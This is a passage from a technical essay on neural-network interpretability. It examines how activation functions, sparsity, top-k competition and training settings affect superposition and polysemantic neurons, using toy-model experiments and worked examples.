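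So superposition in this model depends on treating negative values differently from positive ones. *Controlling Superposition* varies this difference using "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a slope between 0 (ordinary ReLU) and 1 (no nonlinearity). For two equally important and very rare features, with the best weights for each slope s, the loss from sharing is 2s²/(1 + s²) times the loss from dropping one. This ratio is 2 per cent at a slope of 0.1, 40 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.9, so even a very weak nonlinearity makes sharing worthwhile, at least in this tiny case.

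### Fractions of a dimension

The switch between dropping, sharing and dedicating a dimension is often abrupt. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain this with a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature stored at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. The best solution can split dimensions between features if capacity has diminishing returns, but if it has increasing returns, every feature gets a capacity of either 1 or 0 and there is no superposition.

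One toy model, whose neurons square their pre-activations, has been solved exactly. Whether features share hidden dimensions in this model depends on kurtosis, which measures how much a feature's values are concentrated in rare, large bursts. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and features with a kurtosis of 3 or below never share. A feature that is absent 90% of the time and normally distributed otherwise has a kurtosis of 30, and such features share over a wide range of importance. Squaring doesn't prevent this, even though it rewards a feature for concentrating on one neuron, because the model's output is a plain sum of squares. Rotating the hidden vector leaves that sum unchanged, so the reward disappears. An activation function can therefore encourage features to align with neurons only if the surrounding layers treat aligned and unaligned features differently.

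### Filtering at the output, neurons in the middle

The basic model of Elhage and colleagues applies a ReLU at the output, where it filters interference, but applies no activation function to the hidden vector h. As a result, h has no privileged basis, and the model has no neurons in the sense that matters for polysemanticity.

To get neurons, they put another ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

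x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A ReLU at the output makes superposition possible, but adding one to the hidden layer prevents the model from storing two features in opposite directions. With W = (1, −1), the second feature alone produces a pre-activation of −0.6, which the hidden ReLU sets to zero, so the output layer never receives it.

For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models of this kind, with ten features and five neurons, and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared, and some models had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. So ReLU on the hidden layer aligns features with neurons, but neurons can still be polysemantic when features are rare.

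The researchers point out a weakness in this experiment. The task is only to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU just gets in the way, and the model learns to avoid its effect. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves their inputs unchanged.

They therefore tried a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of every feature. Each feature takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and only 40 neurons, the models again gave each neuron a single feature when features were common and used superposition when they were rare. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weak activations come from a mixture of features.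 The same pattern undermined the human ratings of SoLU neurons, and here it appears with plain ReLU in a model whose features we know.

One of the models also shows how a neuron shared by two features can still be useful. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ and 2. When A is at 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output and an incorrect 4 to B's. When B is at −1, the value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. Almost all the interference is therefore from A to B. A separate neuron pushes B's output far below zero whenever A would have disturbed it, and the output ReLU removes the negative result. The purpose of this second neuron would be hard to infer from its weights alone.

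### Swapping the function

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* replaces the ReLU with five other functions: GELU, the similar SiLU (also called Swish), sigmoid, tanh and SoLU. Because the function is replaced at the output, the experiment tests how well each one filters interference and doesn't test neurons.

The two-feature example shows what to expect. The table takes W = (1, −1), no bias, and an input of (0.8, 0).

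| Output function | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | (0.80, −0.80) | 0.64 |
| ReLU | (0.80, 0) | 0 |
| GELU | (0.63, −0.17) | 0.06 |
| Tanh | (0.66, −0.66) | 0.46 |
| Sigmoid | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.11 |
| SoLU | (0.67, −0.13) | 0.04 |

Training can change the weights and biases, so these errors are only a starting point. But no choice of weights solves the problem for tanh, because it treats negative and positive values alike and cannot discard the negative ones. The trained tanh models behaved almost like linear ones, giving whole dimensions to the most important features and ignoring the rest. This does not show that tanh makes networks interpretable, because the features in this task are never negative, so half of tanh's range is wasted. A task with negative features could give a different result.

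GELU and SiLU models used superposition less than ReLU models. They generally represented at most two features per dimension, with one dominant. With two features and one dimension, they often represented only one feature even when features were so rare that ReLU models nearly always represented both. The study argues from this that GELU and SiLU would be more interpretable in larger models, but that goes well beyond what the experiment can show, because its models had no hidden neurons.

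The sigmoid and SoLU results are harder to interpret. In a larger version with 200 features and 20 dimensions, the study reports nearly 20 features per dimension for both functions when features are rare. This can't be a literal count, because 200 features in 20 dimensions is only ten per dimension. If the study uses the measure from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which divides the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared weights, then large weights would inflate the reported number of features per dimension. Both functions need large weights. A sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of zero, so to output 0.01 for an absent feature and 0.9 for a strong one, its input must rise from −4.6 to 2.2. With 200 outputs, SoLU needs an input of about 4 to return 1 if the other inputs are zero.

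According to the study, SoLU is also a poor fit for the task. At the output, it makes the reconstructed features compete, so a two-feature model would return 0.4 and 0.4 even if the values entering SoLU were correct at 0.8 and 0.8.

An informal follow-up, posted on a forum, ran the original toy model with 26 functions besides ReLU. It also found little superposition with tanh, and the final loss hardly differed between functions even where the amount of superposition differed a lot. However, its statements about the functions of most interest conflict. It describes GELU as a smoother ReLU with less superposition, then lists GELU among the functions with the most. With SoLU, superposition declined as features became rarer, but a companion exercise by the same author, using different code, found a great deal of it. Sigmoid showed enormous superposition in one exercise and little in the other,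 and the author suspects a bug. The tanh result is probably solid, because it has a clear explanation and has come up repeatedly. These surveys don't establish whether SoLU increases or decreases superposition.

### The same loss with very different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues measured neurons directly. To vary the number of neurons independently of everything else, they put an ordinary hidden layer between a compressed input and the output. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into an input of 64 numbers. The hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU neurons, then performs one of three tasks. The decoder task is to recover the 512 original features. The re-projector task is to produce a different random compression of them. In the absolute-value task, the model receives the compressed difference between two feature lists and has to return the absolute value of each difference. Each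 feature is present in one input out of 64, so a typical input contains eight features.

To compute their monosemanticity score, they present each feature on its own at full strength and divide a neuron's largest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds at 0.9 to one feature and at 0.1 to three others scores 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. They count a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. This test is much stricter than having a rater look at a neuron's top examples, because weak responses count fully. However, it misses neurons that fire wrongly only when several features occur together.

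For the decoder, models trained with different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for most of the 512 features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. All the models used the ReLU activation function.

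The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. A negative bias works as a threshold against interference. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about an eighth, so with eight other features present, a neuron tuned to one feature picks up stray input of roughly 0.2. In one of the trained models, the monosemantic neurons did not activate until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4, twice the stray input.

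This suggested a way to produce such neurons deliberately. Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1, low enough that no neuron fired. Neurons that don't fire get no training signal, so they slowly raised the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, and stopped raising them for the second half of training. The models then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before. The more usual way to get sparse neurons, penalising activity directly, did no better.

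Some polysemantic neurons remained, slightly more than there were numbers in the input. There were 65 for an input of 64 numbers, 33 for 32, and 130 for 128. Together they compute a nearly linear function that slightly raises each feature's output in proportion to its apparent strength. This is useful because a weak signal is probably interference but might be real, so the best guess is a little above zero. A linear function of 64 numbers needs no more than about 64 neurons, which explains the approximate count. The researchers don't know why there is usually one more.

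The method also worked with GELU, but the starting bias mattered much more. With ReLU, any starting bias below about −0.13 worked. With GELU, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of around −1, slightly below the input where GELU reaches its minimum. So whether ReLU or GELU looks better could depend on the starting bias used to compare them.

They also tried SoLU, which would have been the most direct toy test of Anthropic's idea. It behaved so differently that they stopped, and they report no clear results.

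These experiments are partial evidence against the argument in *Interpretability isn't free* that a monosemantic model can't match an ordinary one of the same size. The layer had twice as many neurons as features, so features didn't have to share neurons. With fewer neurons than features, a negative starting bias still produced many more monosemantic neurons, and the loss was slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and indistinguishable with 16 to 128. The number of features present at once was what limited monosemanticity. When a typical input contained 128 features, twice the size of the compressed input, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

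More monosemantic models had lower loss on the absolute-value task, but they were harder to produce. A starting bias of −1 didn't produce them reliably without a higher learning rate or a slower drift of the biases. Jermyn and colleagues call their method somewhat fragile for this reason. Training settings alone can move a model from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic, so a survey that trains each activation function in one standard way may be comparing how well the settings suit each function.

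### Neurons for clusters

A more recent paper, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026), compares four activation functions on the hidden layer itself, including the gated kind that current language models use. The experiment uses synthetic data in clusters, each with its own rule for the answer. In the simplest setting there are 25 clusters, and each input has 60 numbers. The first 25 show which cluster the input belongs to, the next 25 contain one predictive number for each cluster, and the last ten are noise. For an input from cluster 7, the answer depends only on the seventh predictive number, through a curve such as a sine. The network has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and receives no cluster label apart from the input.

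They use two scores. The specialization score measures what share of a neuron's weight vector lies along the directions that matter for a single cluster. A neuron with a weight of 3 on the number that identifies cluster 7, 4 on that cluster's predictive number and 1 on something else scores √(3² + 4²)/√(3² + 4² + 1²) = 0.98. A neuron counts as specialized if it scores at least 0.9. For gated neurons, the gate and the linear value must both reach 0.9 for the same cluster. The monosemanticity score is the share of a specialized neuron's squared activation that comes from its own cluster.

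The table shows the simplest and hardest settings. The hardest has 50 clusters with three predictive directions each. ReGLU is SwiGLU with a ReLU gate. "Active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 per cent of the network's output by the researchers' measure of importance. The last two columns follow from the others and count specialized neurons that get more than half of their squared activation from their own cluster.

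| Clusters | Function | Active neurons | Specialized | Mean monosemanticity score | Specialized and over half, share of active | Number of such neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 | 10% | 401 |
| 25 | GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 | 36% | 153 |
| 25 | ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 | 42% | 172 |
| 25 | SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 | 41% | 103 |
| 50 | ReLU | 3,378 | 24% | 0.98 | 24% | 819 |
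| 50 | GELU | 1,068 | 71% | 0.72 | 56% | 602 |
| 50 | ReGLU | 387 | 95% | 1.00 | 95% | 368 |
| 50 | SwiGLU | 483 | 63% | 0.59 | 36% | 173 |

Which activation function looks best depends on the metric. ReLU has the largest number of monosemantic neurons but the smallest proportion, because it keeps thousands of neurons active while the others use hundreds. GELU ranks near the top for specialization but near the bottom for monosemanticity score. ReGLU does well on nearly every metric.

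ReLU and ReGLU, which can output an exact zero, have higher monosemanticity scores than their smooth counterparts, GELU and SwiGLU, in both of these settings and in an intermediate one with 50 clusters and one predictive direction per cluster. Gating has no consistent effect. With 50 clusters, SwiGLU scores about the same as GELU in one setting and lower in the other.

Part of this may come from how the score treats small values. Suppose a GELU neuron has an average squared activation of 1 in its own cluster and sits at the bottom of GELU's dip, at −0.17, in the 49 others. Its score is 1/(1 + 49·0.17²), or 0.41, so it fails the test of getting more than half its activity from one cluster. Yet a constant −0.17 carries no information, and a bias in the next layer can cancel it. A neuron that varied between 0 and −0.17 in response to the other clusters would carry information about them, but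 the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. An exact zero still helps a person reading activations, who doesn't have to wonder whether a small value means something.

Gating did help with prediction, as ReGLU and SwiGLU networks needed less data than ReLU and GELU networks to reach a given error. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the problem, ReLU neurons that start from small random weights each line up with a single cluster early in training. The theorem concerns only weights, and they distinguish this alignment from monosemanticity.

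Superposition would have helped these networks very little, because they had at least 80 neurons for every cluster. Each input also belongs to exactly one cluster, so the features a neuron might detect never occur together. Neurons specialized by themselves under these conditions with every function tried, which is reassuring, but polysemanticity is a problem in networks that have too few neurons for their features.

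### What the toy models leave out of language modelling

Language models probably have too few neurons to give each feature its own, or at least behave as though they do. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about modestly famous people, including some of the researchers themselves, who presumably appear less than once per million tokens. An activation function that separates common features may do little to separate features this rare.

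However, the number of neurons may be the wrong constraint to consider, because language models are limited by computation. An ordinary layer computes every neuron on every token, including the inactive ones. Elhage and colleagues argue that if inactive neurons required no computation, splitting a shared neuron into dedicated ones would add none, and superposition would probably stop being the best solution. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this computation by running only some blocks of neurons on each token. Jermyn and colleagues tried the cruder approach of randomly removing connections from their wide layers, but the loss rose so much that an ordinary layer performed better for the same amount of computation.

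Real features also tend to occur in groups, whereas most toy data draws every feature independently. German words appear together, for example, and so do the parts of a computer program. A language model's MLP layer also builds new features by combining existing ones, instead of only recovering features that were mixed beforehand. For example, a neuron may fire on numbers only if they count people. Of the toy tasks here, only the absolute values and the clustered rules require much computation. The toy models also mostly train on squared error, while language models train on the probability of the next token, and the loss function may itself affect polysemanticity.

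Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as their toy models do, but are much less sure that the pentagons will carry over. Toy models have not yet shown clearly how SoLU affects hidden neurons. The surveys apply it at the output, the one attempt to use it on hidden neurons gave no clear results, and none of these experiments includes the layer normalization that SoLU needs in a language model. A fairly small experiment could test this by training on the decoder task with fewer neurons than features, using SoLU on the hidden layer with and without normalization, and trying several learning rates and starting biases for each. Because the features are known, weak activations would be as easy to check as strong ones.

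## Can neurons be polysemantic without superposition?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that neurons could still be polysemantic in models that Anthropic researchers trained with 1-hot activations, meaning that only one neuron in the layer is active at a time. If superposition were the only cause of polysemanticity, this restriction should have eliminated it, because the network could no longer spread a feature over a combination of neurons.

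They had expected a model without superposition to predict text much worse but have monosemantic neurons, which would have made it valuable for research even if nobody wanted to use it. But the neurons were still polysemantic, and they concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable".

### Four features and one neuron

They explain the result with a small example. Suppose a text contains four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together. Each is always followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, so it can make only two different predictions. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. This is the cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

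If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron fires, so the loss is zero. On the other three quarters of inputs, the model has to divide its probability equally among three tokens, so the loss is ln 3. The average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for both.

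This isn't superposition, at least under the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which requires that features have overlapping directions and that some decoder can still recover each one. Here A and B produce exactly the same activation, so nothing later in the model could tell them apart.

The example generalises easily. With m equally likely features and a neuron that fires for a share q of them, the model chooses among qm tokens when the neuron fires and (1 − q)m when it doesn't:

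loss = q·ln(qm) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)m) = ln m − H(q)

H(q) = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q)

H(q) is the entropy of the neuron's yes-or-no signal, which measures how much information the signal gives on average. It peaks at ln 2 when q is one half, so the best neuron fires half the time. With 1,000 features, a neuron that fires for just one of them lowers the loss of 6.91 by only 0.008, because it is nearly always silent and its silence rules out only one feature. A neuron that fires for 500 features lowers the loss by 0.69.

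### Unequal frequencies and squared error

When some features are more common than others, the loss is the entropy of the features minus H(q), where q is now the total frequency of the features that make the neuron fire. The loss is still lowest when the neuron fires as close to half the time as possible, but a single common feature may be enough for that. The table compares a neuron that fires only for A with one that fires for A and D. It also gives the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right token, 0 for the others).

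| Frequencies of A, B, C, D | Cross-entropy, A only | Cross-entropy, A and D | Squared error, A only | Squared error, A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.824 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.367 | 0.400 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.330 | 0.440 | 0.200 | 0.275 |

The monosemantic neuron has the lower cross-entropy only in the last row, where one feature is very common. Even there, a neuron that fires for B, C and D but not for A would have the same loss, because it makes the same distinction. A feature of language is unlikely to be that dominant. If the frequencies of 512 features followed the power law that Jermyn and colleagues used in some of their toy models, the most common would have a share of about 19 per cent, and a single neuron would still have a lower loss if it fired for several features.

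With squared error, by contrast, the two neurons have equal loss when the frequencies are equal, and the monosemantic one has lower loss in the second row. This matches a caveat from Bricken and colleagues, who say that models trained on squared error may do equally well with either kind of neuron and sometimes do better with the monosemantic kind. In the squared-error model of Scherlis and colleagues, the most important features each get their own dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none.

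So results from toy models trained on squared error may overstate how easily language models can be made monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues found equal losses for monosemantic and polysemantic networks, but according to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that this was specific to the original task. Sparse autoencoders are trained on squared error, which Bricken and colleagues see as an advantage, but *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that they too become polysemantic when features often occur together.

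### More neurons

One neuron is extremely few for four features, so the next step is to add neurons. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely features and at most one neuron can fire at a time. N neurons can then sort the features into N + 1 groups, because the features for which no neuron fires also form a group. The table gives the cross-entropy for two groupings. In the first, each neuron fires for one feature and no neuron fires for the rest. In the second, the groups are as equal in size as possible.

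| Neurons | One feature per neuron | Features divided evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.90 | 6.21 |
| 100 | 6.12 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 3.11 | 0.69 |
| 900 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 999 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of polysemantic neurons disappears only when there are about as many neurons as features. Language models probably have far fewer neurons than features, so if this picture is roughly right, polysemantic neurons still have an advantage in them.

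But the same arithmetic shows that competition can greatly reduce polysemanticity. If neurons can fire in any combination, ten of them can distinguish 1,024 cases, which is enough to bring the loss on 1,000 features to zero. Each neuron in such a code fires for about 500 features. Allowing only one neuron to fire at a time rules out this code, and with 500 neurons the best arrangement has about two features per neuron. These neurons are still polysemantic, but a neuron that fires for two features is far easier to study than one that fires for 500.

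### How realistic is the example?

Assuming that the neuron is either on or off is restrictive, and the case against monosemantic neurons is stronger without that assumption. With the four tokens numbered 0 to 3, the neuron can take the value 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on the feature. If the model gives token t the score 10·(a·t − t²/2) when the neuron's value is a, the correct token always scores at least 5 points higher than any other, and the average loss is about 0.01. One neuron then represents all four features almost perfectly. This requires each feature to have its own fixed strength, which real features may not have. The example also makes it less clear that a single active neuron rules out superposition, since a later layer can recover all four features from one number.

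In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past the MLP layer, so the model doesn't rely on the neuron alone. If the residual stream already separates A and C from B and D, a neuron that fires for both A and B lets the model distinguish all four, and the loss can be close to zero. If the neuron fires only for A, the model still can't tell B from D, and the loss is about 0.35.

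However, the example makes the grouping look more arbitrary than it probably is. Each of the four features predicts a different token, so pairing A with B is no better than pairing A with C. If A and B predicted the same token, a neuron that fired for both would bring the loss down to 0.35, while one that fired for A and C would leave it at 0.69. Training should therefore tend to group features with similar consequences, such as different kinds of base64. Bricken and colleagues saw something like this in a small language model, where the extracted features that predict similar tokens tended to have similar directions. Some of the neurons that the argument predicts might then be broad but still describable, like the SoLU neuron for hexadecimal notation.

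### How much did the experiments show?

Bricken and colleagues describe the experiments in only a few sentences. They don't give the size of the models, the method that made activations sparse, the number of neurons they examined or the share that were polysemantic. Their contributions note credits Brian Chen with models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation", which is weaker than 1-hot and allows for some combinations. Chen came up with the four-feature example to explain the results after seeing them, so the experiments did not test it as a prediction.

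The most important missing figure is the share of neurons that were polysemantic. If nine tenths of the neurons in Chen's models had been monosemantic, the rest would still show that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, but the architecture would look rather successful. The paper's tone suggests the results were much worse than this, but readers can't check.

Bricken and colleagues do not believe that architectural changes can produce fully monosemantic language models. That seems right as long as features outnumber neurons, because training still favors using one neuron for several features even when activations are sparse. But an activation function might still raise the share of interpretable neurons. The argument compares the best solutions under one fixed constraint, so it doesn't establish whether a different constraint would lead to fewer meanings per neuron. SoLU did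 raise the share of neurons that looked interpretable when they fired strongly.

Bricken and colleagues also have a reply to this. They think SoLU may have made some neurons easier to interpret and others harder, and that networks typically respond this way when researchers try to disentangle them. But this claim is separate from the four-feature argument, and it depends on how much the small activations in a SoLU model contribute to the model's computation, which remains unsettled.

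### Features at an angle

Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, but both neurons respond to both features. Partly for this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than the behaviour of neurons.

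Activation functions may be best suited to removing polysemanticity that occurs without superposition, since rotating the features to align with neurons requires no extra neurons and loses no information. SoLU penalises spreading a feature across several neurons, so some of its benefit could have come from aligning features that were never in superposition, although nobody has tested this.

Lawrence Chan's essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) describes three alternatives to superposition as explanations for polysemanticity. One is that features lie at an angle to the neurons. Another is that networks may represent some features nonlinearly, so that no direction corresponds to them. Chan cites a January 2024 update from Anthropic, which found that forcing sparse activations on a one-layer transformer can have this effect. If so, pushing harder for sparsity could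 replace one obstacle to interpretation with another. The third is that a network may memorise data in something like a binary code, without meaningful features at all. Chan admits that he has no concrete example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

Small networks trained to compute absolute values, or to check whether two inputs were both true, seemed to settle on polysemantic solutions even when they were wide enough to reach zero loss consistently. So having enough neurons doesn't ensure that training will find a monosemantic solution.

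### Collisions by chance

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) describes one way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Because neurons start with random weights, one neuron may start out as the best detector of both dogs and airplanes. Training then strengthens both connections, and the neuron ends up representing both features even though other neurons are free.

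The toy model is similar to the basic one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with m features and N ≥ m neurons. Each feature has one weight for each neuron, and every training input contains exactly one feature. To make the neurons matter individually, the loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

The penalty starts a race between neurons. If a feature's squared weights add up to s, then (leaving out interference and a constant factor) a positive weight w changes at the rate

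w·(1 − s) − λ

Weights above a boundary of λ/(1 − s) grow, and those below it shrink. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so that s is 0.7, and λ is 0.135. The boundary is 0.45, so the first two weights grow and the third shrinks. As the first two grow, s approaches 1 and the boundary rises until it passes the second weight, which then shrinks too. Eventually only one neuron represents the feature, most likely the one that started with the largest weight.

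Any two features have a chance of 1/N of starting with the same favourite neuron, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, and interference pushes at least one of the features off the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, and the collision costs nothing, because the output ReLU separates the two features just as it does when a toy model stores two of them in one number. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

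m² / 4N

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and still four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models across this range and found the formula fairly accurate. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, so widening the layer is an inefficient way to remove polysemanticity.

The L1 penalty that aligns features with neurons also makes it hard to undo collisions, where two features share a neuron. If a feature has the weights (−1, 0) on a shared neuron and a free one, it might do just as well alone on the free neuron, with (0, 1). But halfway through a gradual move it would be at (−0.71, 0.71), where its length is the same but its penalty is 41 per cent higher. Gradient descent won't go through this increase, so the feature stays on the shared neuron.

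A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if each feature appeared independently and often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that the assumption is fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that it would be good to test this.

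Both could be right, depending on how often the features appear. When dogs and airplanes appear together at full strength, they cancel, and the squared error is 2. If each appears in a quarter of inputs, this adds 0.125 to the average loss, a strong reason to separate them. If each appears once in a thousand inputs, it adds 0.000002, which may well be too little to overcome the penalty. Rare features matter most in language, so the reply is plausible, but it remains a guess about real networks.

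A more serious limitation for the study of activation functions is that this model's hidden layer has none. A hidden ReLU would rule out the harmless collisions, which need values of both signs, but SwiGLU would allow them, so the mechanism might carry over to the gated layers of current language models. Lecomte and colleagues also point out that a collision can be harmless if the two features occur in different contexts and the rest of the network can use the context to tell them apart. This would also work with ReLU.

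They named activation functions as another possible source of the race between neurons but did not study them. SoLU seems a natural candidate because it sends a much stronger training signal to neurons that are already strong. It might therefore cause features to land on the same neuron by chance, even while it discourages each feature from spreading across several neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) later added noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity, so the effect doesn't depend on the L1 penalty alone.

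Chance collisions probably don't explain all polysemanticity. Under the formula, only a quarter of the neurons are polysemantic even with one neuron per feature, and a layer of 3,072 neurons with 1,000 features would have about 80 polysemantic neurons. Chance collisions might also be easier to fix than superposition. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes one feature, but they had not tried this.

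They also ask whether one can distinguish incidental from necessary polysemanticity by examining only the trained network. Training the same network several times from different random initial weights might be more informative. Chance should pair different features in each run, whereas features that share a neuron because they predict similar tokens should tend to share one again.

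## What happens when only the k strongest neurons may fire?

When Anthropic researchers trained models in which only one neuron per layer was active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. A top-k activation function is less strict. It keeps the k largest pre-activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

TopK(x)ᵢ = xᵢ if xᵢ is among the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise

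Local winner-take-all, a variant of top-k, splits the layer into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. The table shows both methods on a layer of six neurons, with k = 2 for top-k and blocks of two for local winner-take-all.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| ReLU | 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
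| Top-k | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local winner-take-all | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| SoLU | 1.76 | 0.89 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.004 |

The local variant sets the second-strongest neuron in the layer to zero because it shares a block with the strongest. It also keeps the −2, because the only other value in that block is −3. Some versions of top-k also apply ReLU to the winners, which sets any negative values to zero. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) treats ReLU as a competition too, in which each neuron competes against a fixed value of 0. Any number of ReLU neurons in a layer can win on a given input, from none to all, whereas top-k fixes the number of winners in advance.

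### Why some neurons never win

A small change to a winner's pre-activation changes its output by the same amount, so the winner receives the full training signal. A loser's output stays at zero after such a change, so the weights into that neuron don't change on that input. Neuron 3 in the table therefore learns nothing under top-k, but it would still learn slowly under SoLU, where its slope is about 0.06.

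Letting only the k strongest neurons fire gives an advantage to those that happen to be strong early in training. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, found that when k is small, training quickly assigns individual neurons to whole groups of examples. Those neurons keep firing and improving, while others never fire and remain "dead". Their solution was to start with a large k and lower it gradually, for example from 100 to 15 over the first half of training, so that every neuron had a chance to learn.

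Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, instead gave rarely active neurons a handicap in the competition. They multiplied each pre-activation by

exp(β·(target − d))

where d is the share of recent inputs on which the neuron won and the target is the share it would have if all neurons won equally often. With a target of 10 per cent and β at 1.5, the factor is 1.16 for a neuron that never wins and 0.55 for one that wins half the time. The first neuron would then beat the second with a pre-activation of 1 against 2. The factor affects only who wins, and the winners pass on their original values.

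Boosting every neuron towards the same activity uses the layer's capacity fully, but it may be bad for interpretability. A neuron that responds only to base64 should be among the k strongest on very few inputs, and boosting it encourages it to respond to other things too.

### Early uses, mostly for other purposes

Networks that pick out the largest of several numbers date from the 1980s, but the early ones produced only yes-or-no outputs. In 2013, *Compete to Compute*, by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, introduced local competition, inspired by inhibition between nearby neurons in the brain, to networks trained with gradients. The neurons competed in blocks of two, with no other nonlinearity. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.28 per cent of test images, compared with 1.43 per cent for an earlier ReLU network.

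To measure forgetting, they also trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and tested them again on 0 to 4. The local winner-take-all network's error rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent, while a ReLU network's rose from 1.3 to 16.6 per cent. Their explanation is that training on new digits barely changes neurons that are inactive for those digits.

They came closest to measuring interpretability when they counted how many active neurons different digits shared. Similar digits, such as 3 and 8, shared more than dissimilar ones, such as 1 and 2. Digits also shared fewer neurons after training than before, so the network had learned to use different neurons for different inputs. But a neuron active for both 3 and 8 might detect a curve that both contain or respond to two unrelated details, and the count can't distinguish these cases.

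Makhzani and Frey applied top-k to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a hidden layer and then rebuilds it, to learn features useful for classification. A simple classifier trained on the hidden layer misclassified 2.10 per cent of MNIST images with k = 10, 1.35 per cent with k = 25 and 1.54 per cent with k = 40. They also published pictures of the pattern that each hidden neuron detects. The patterns were tiny local marks at k = 100 and longer pen strokes at k = 40. At k = 10, they covered so much of the digit that they no longer divided it into parts. This is informal evidence about interpretability, but it suggests that the sparsest code isn't necessarily the most useful for a person who wants to see the parts.

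To make networks robust to noise, Ahmad and Scheinkman combined a top-k layer with sparse weights. They counted correct answers on MNIST across several noise levels. For networks with one convolutional layer, the count rose from about 74,600 to 100,300, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.1 to 98.4 per cent. With two convolutional layers, the count rose much less, from about 97,000 to 103,800.

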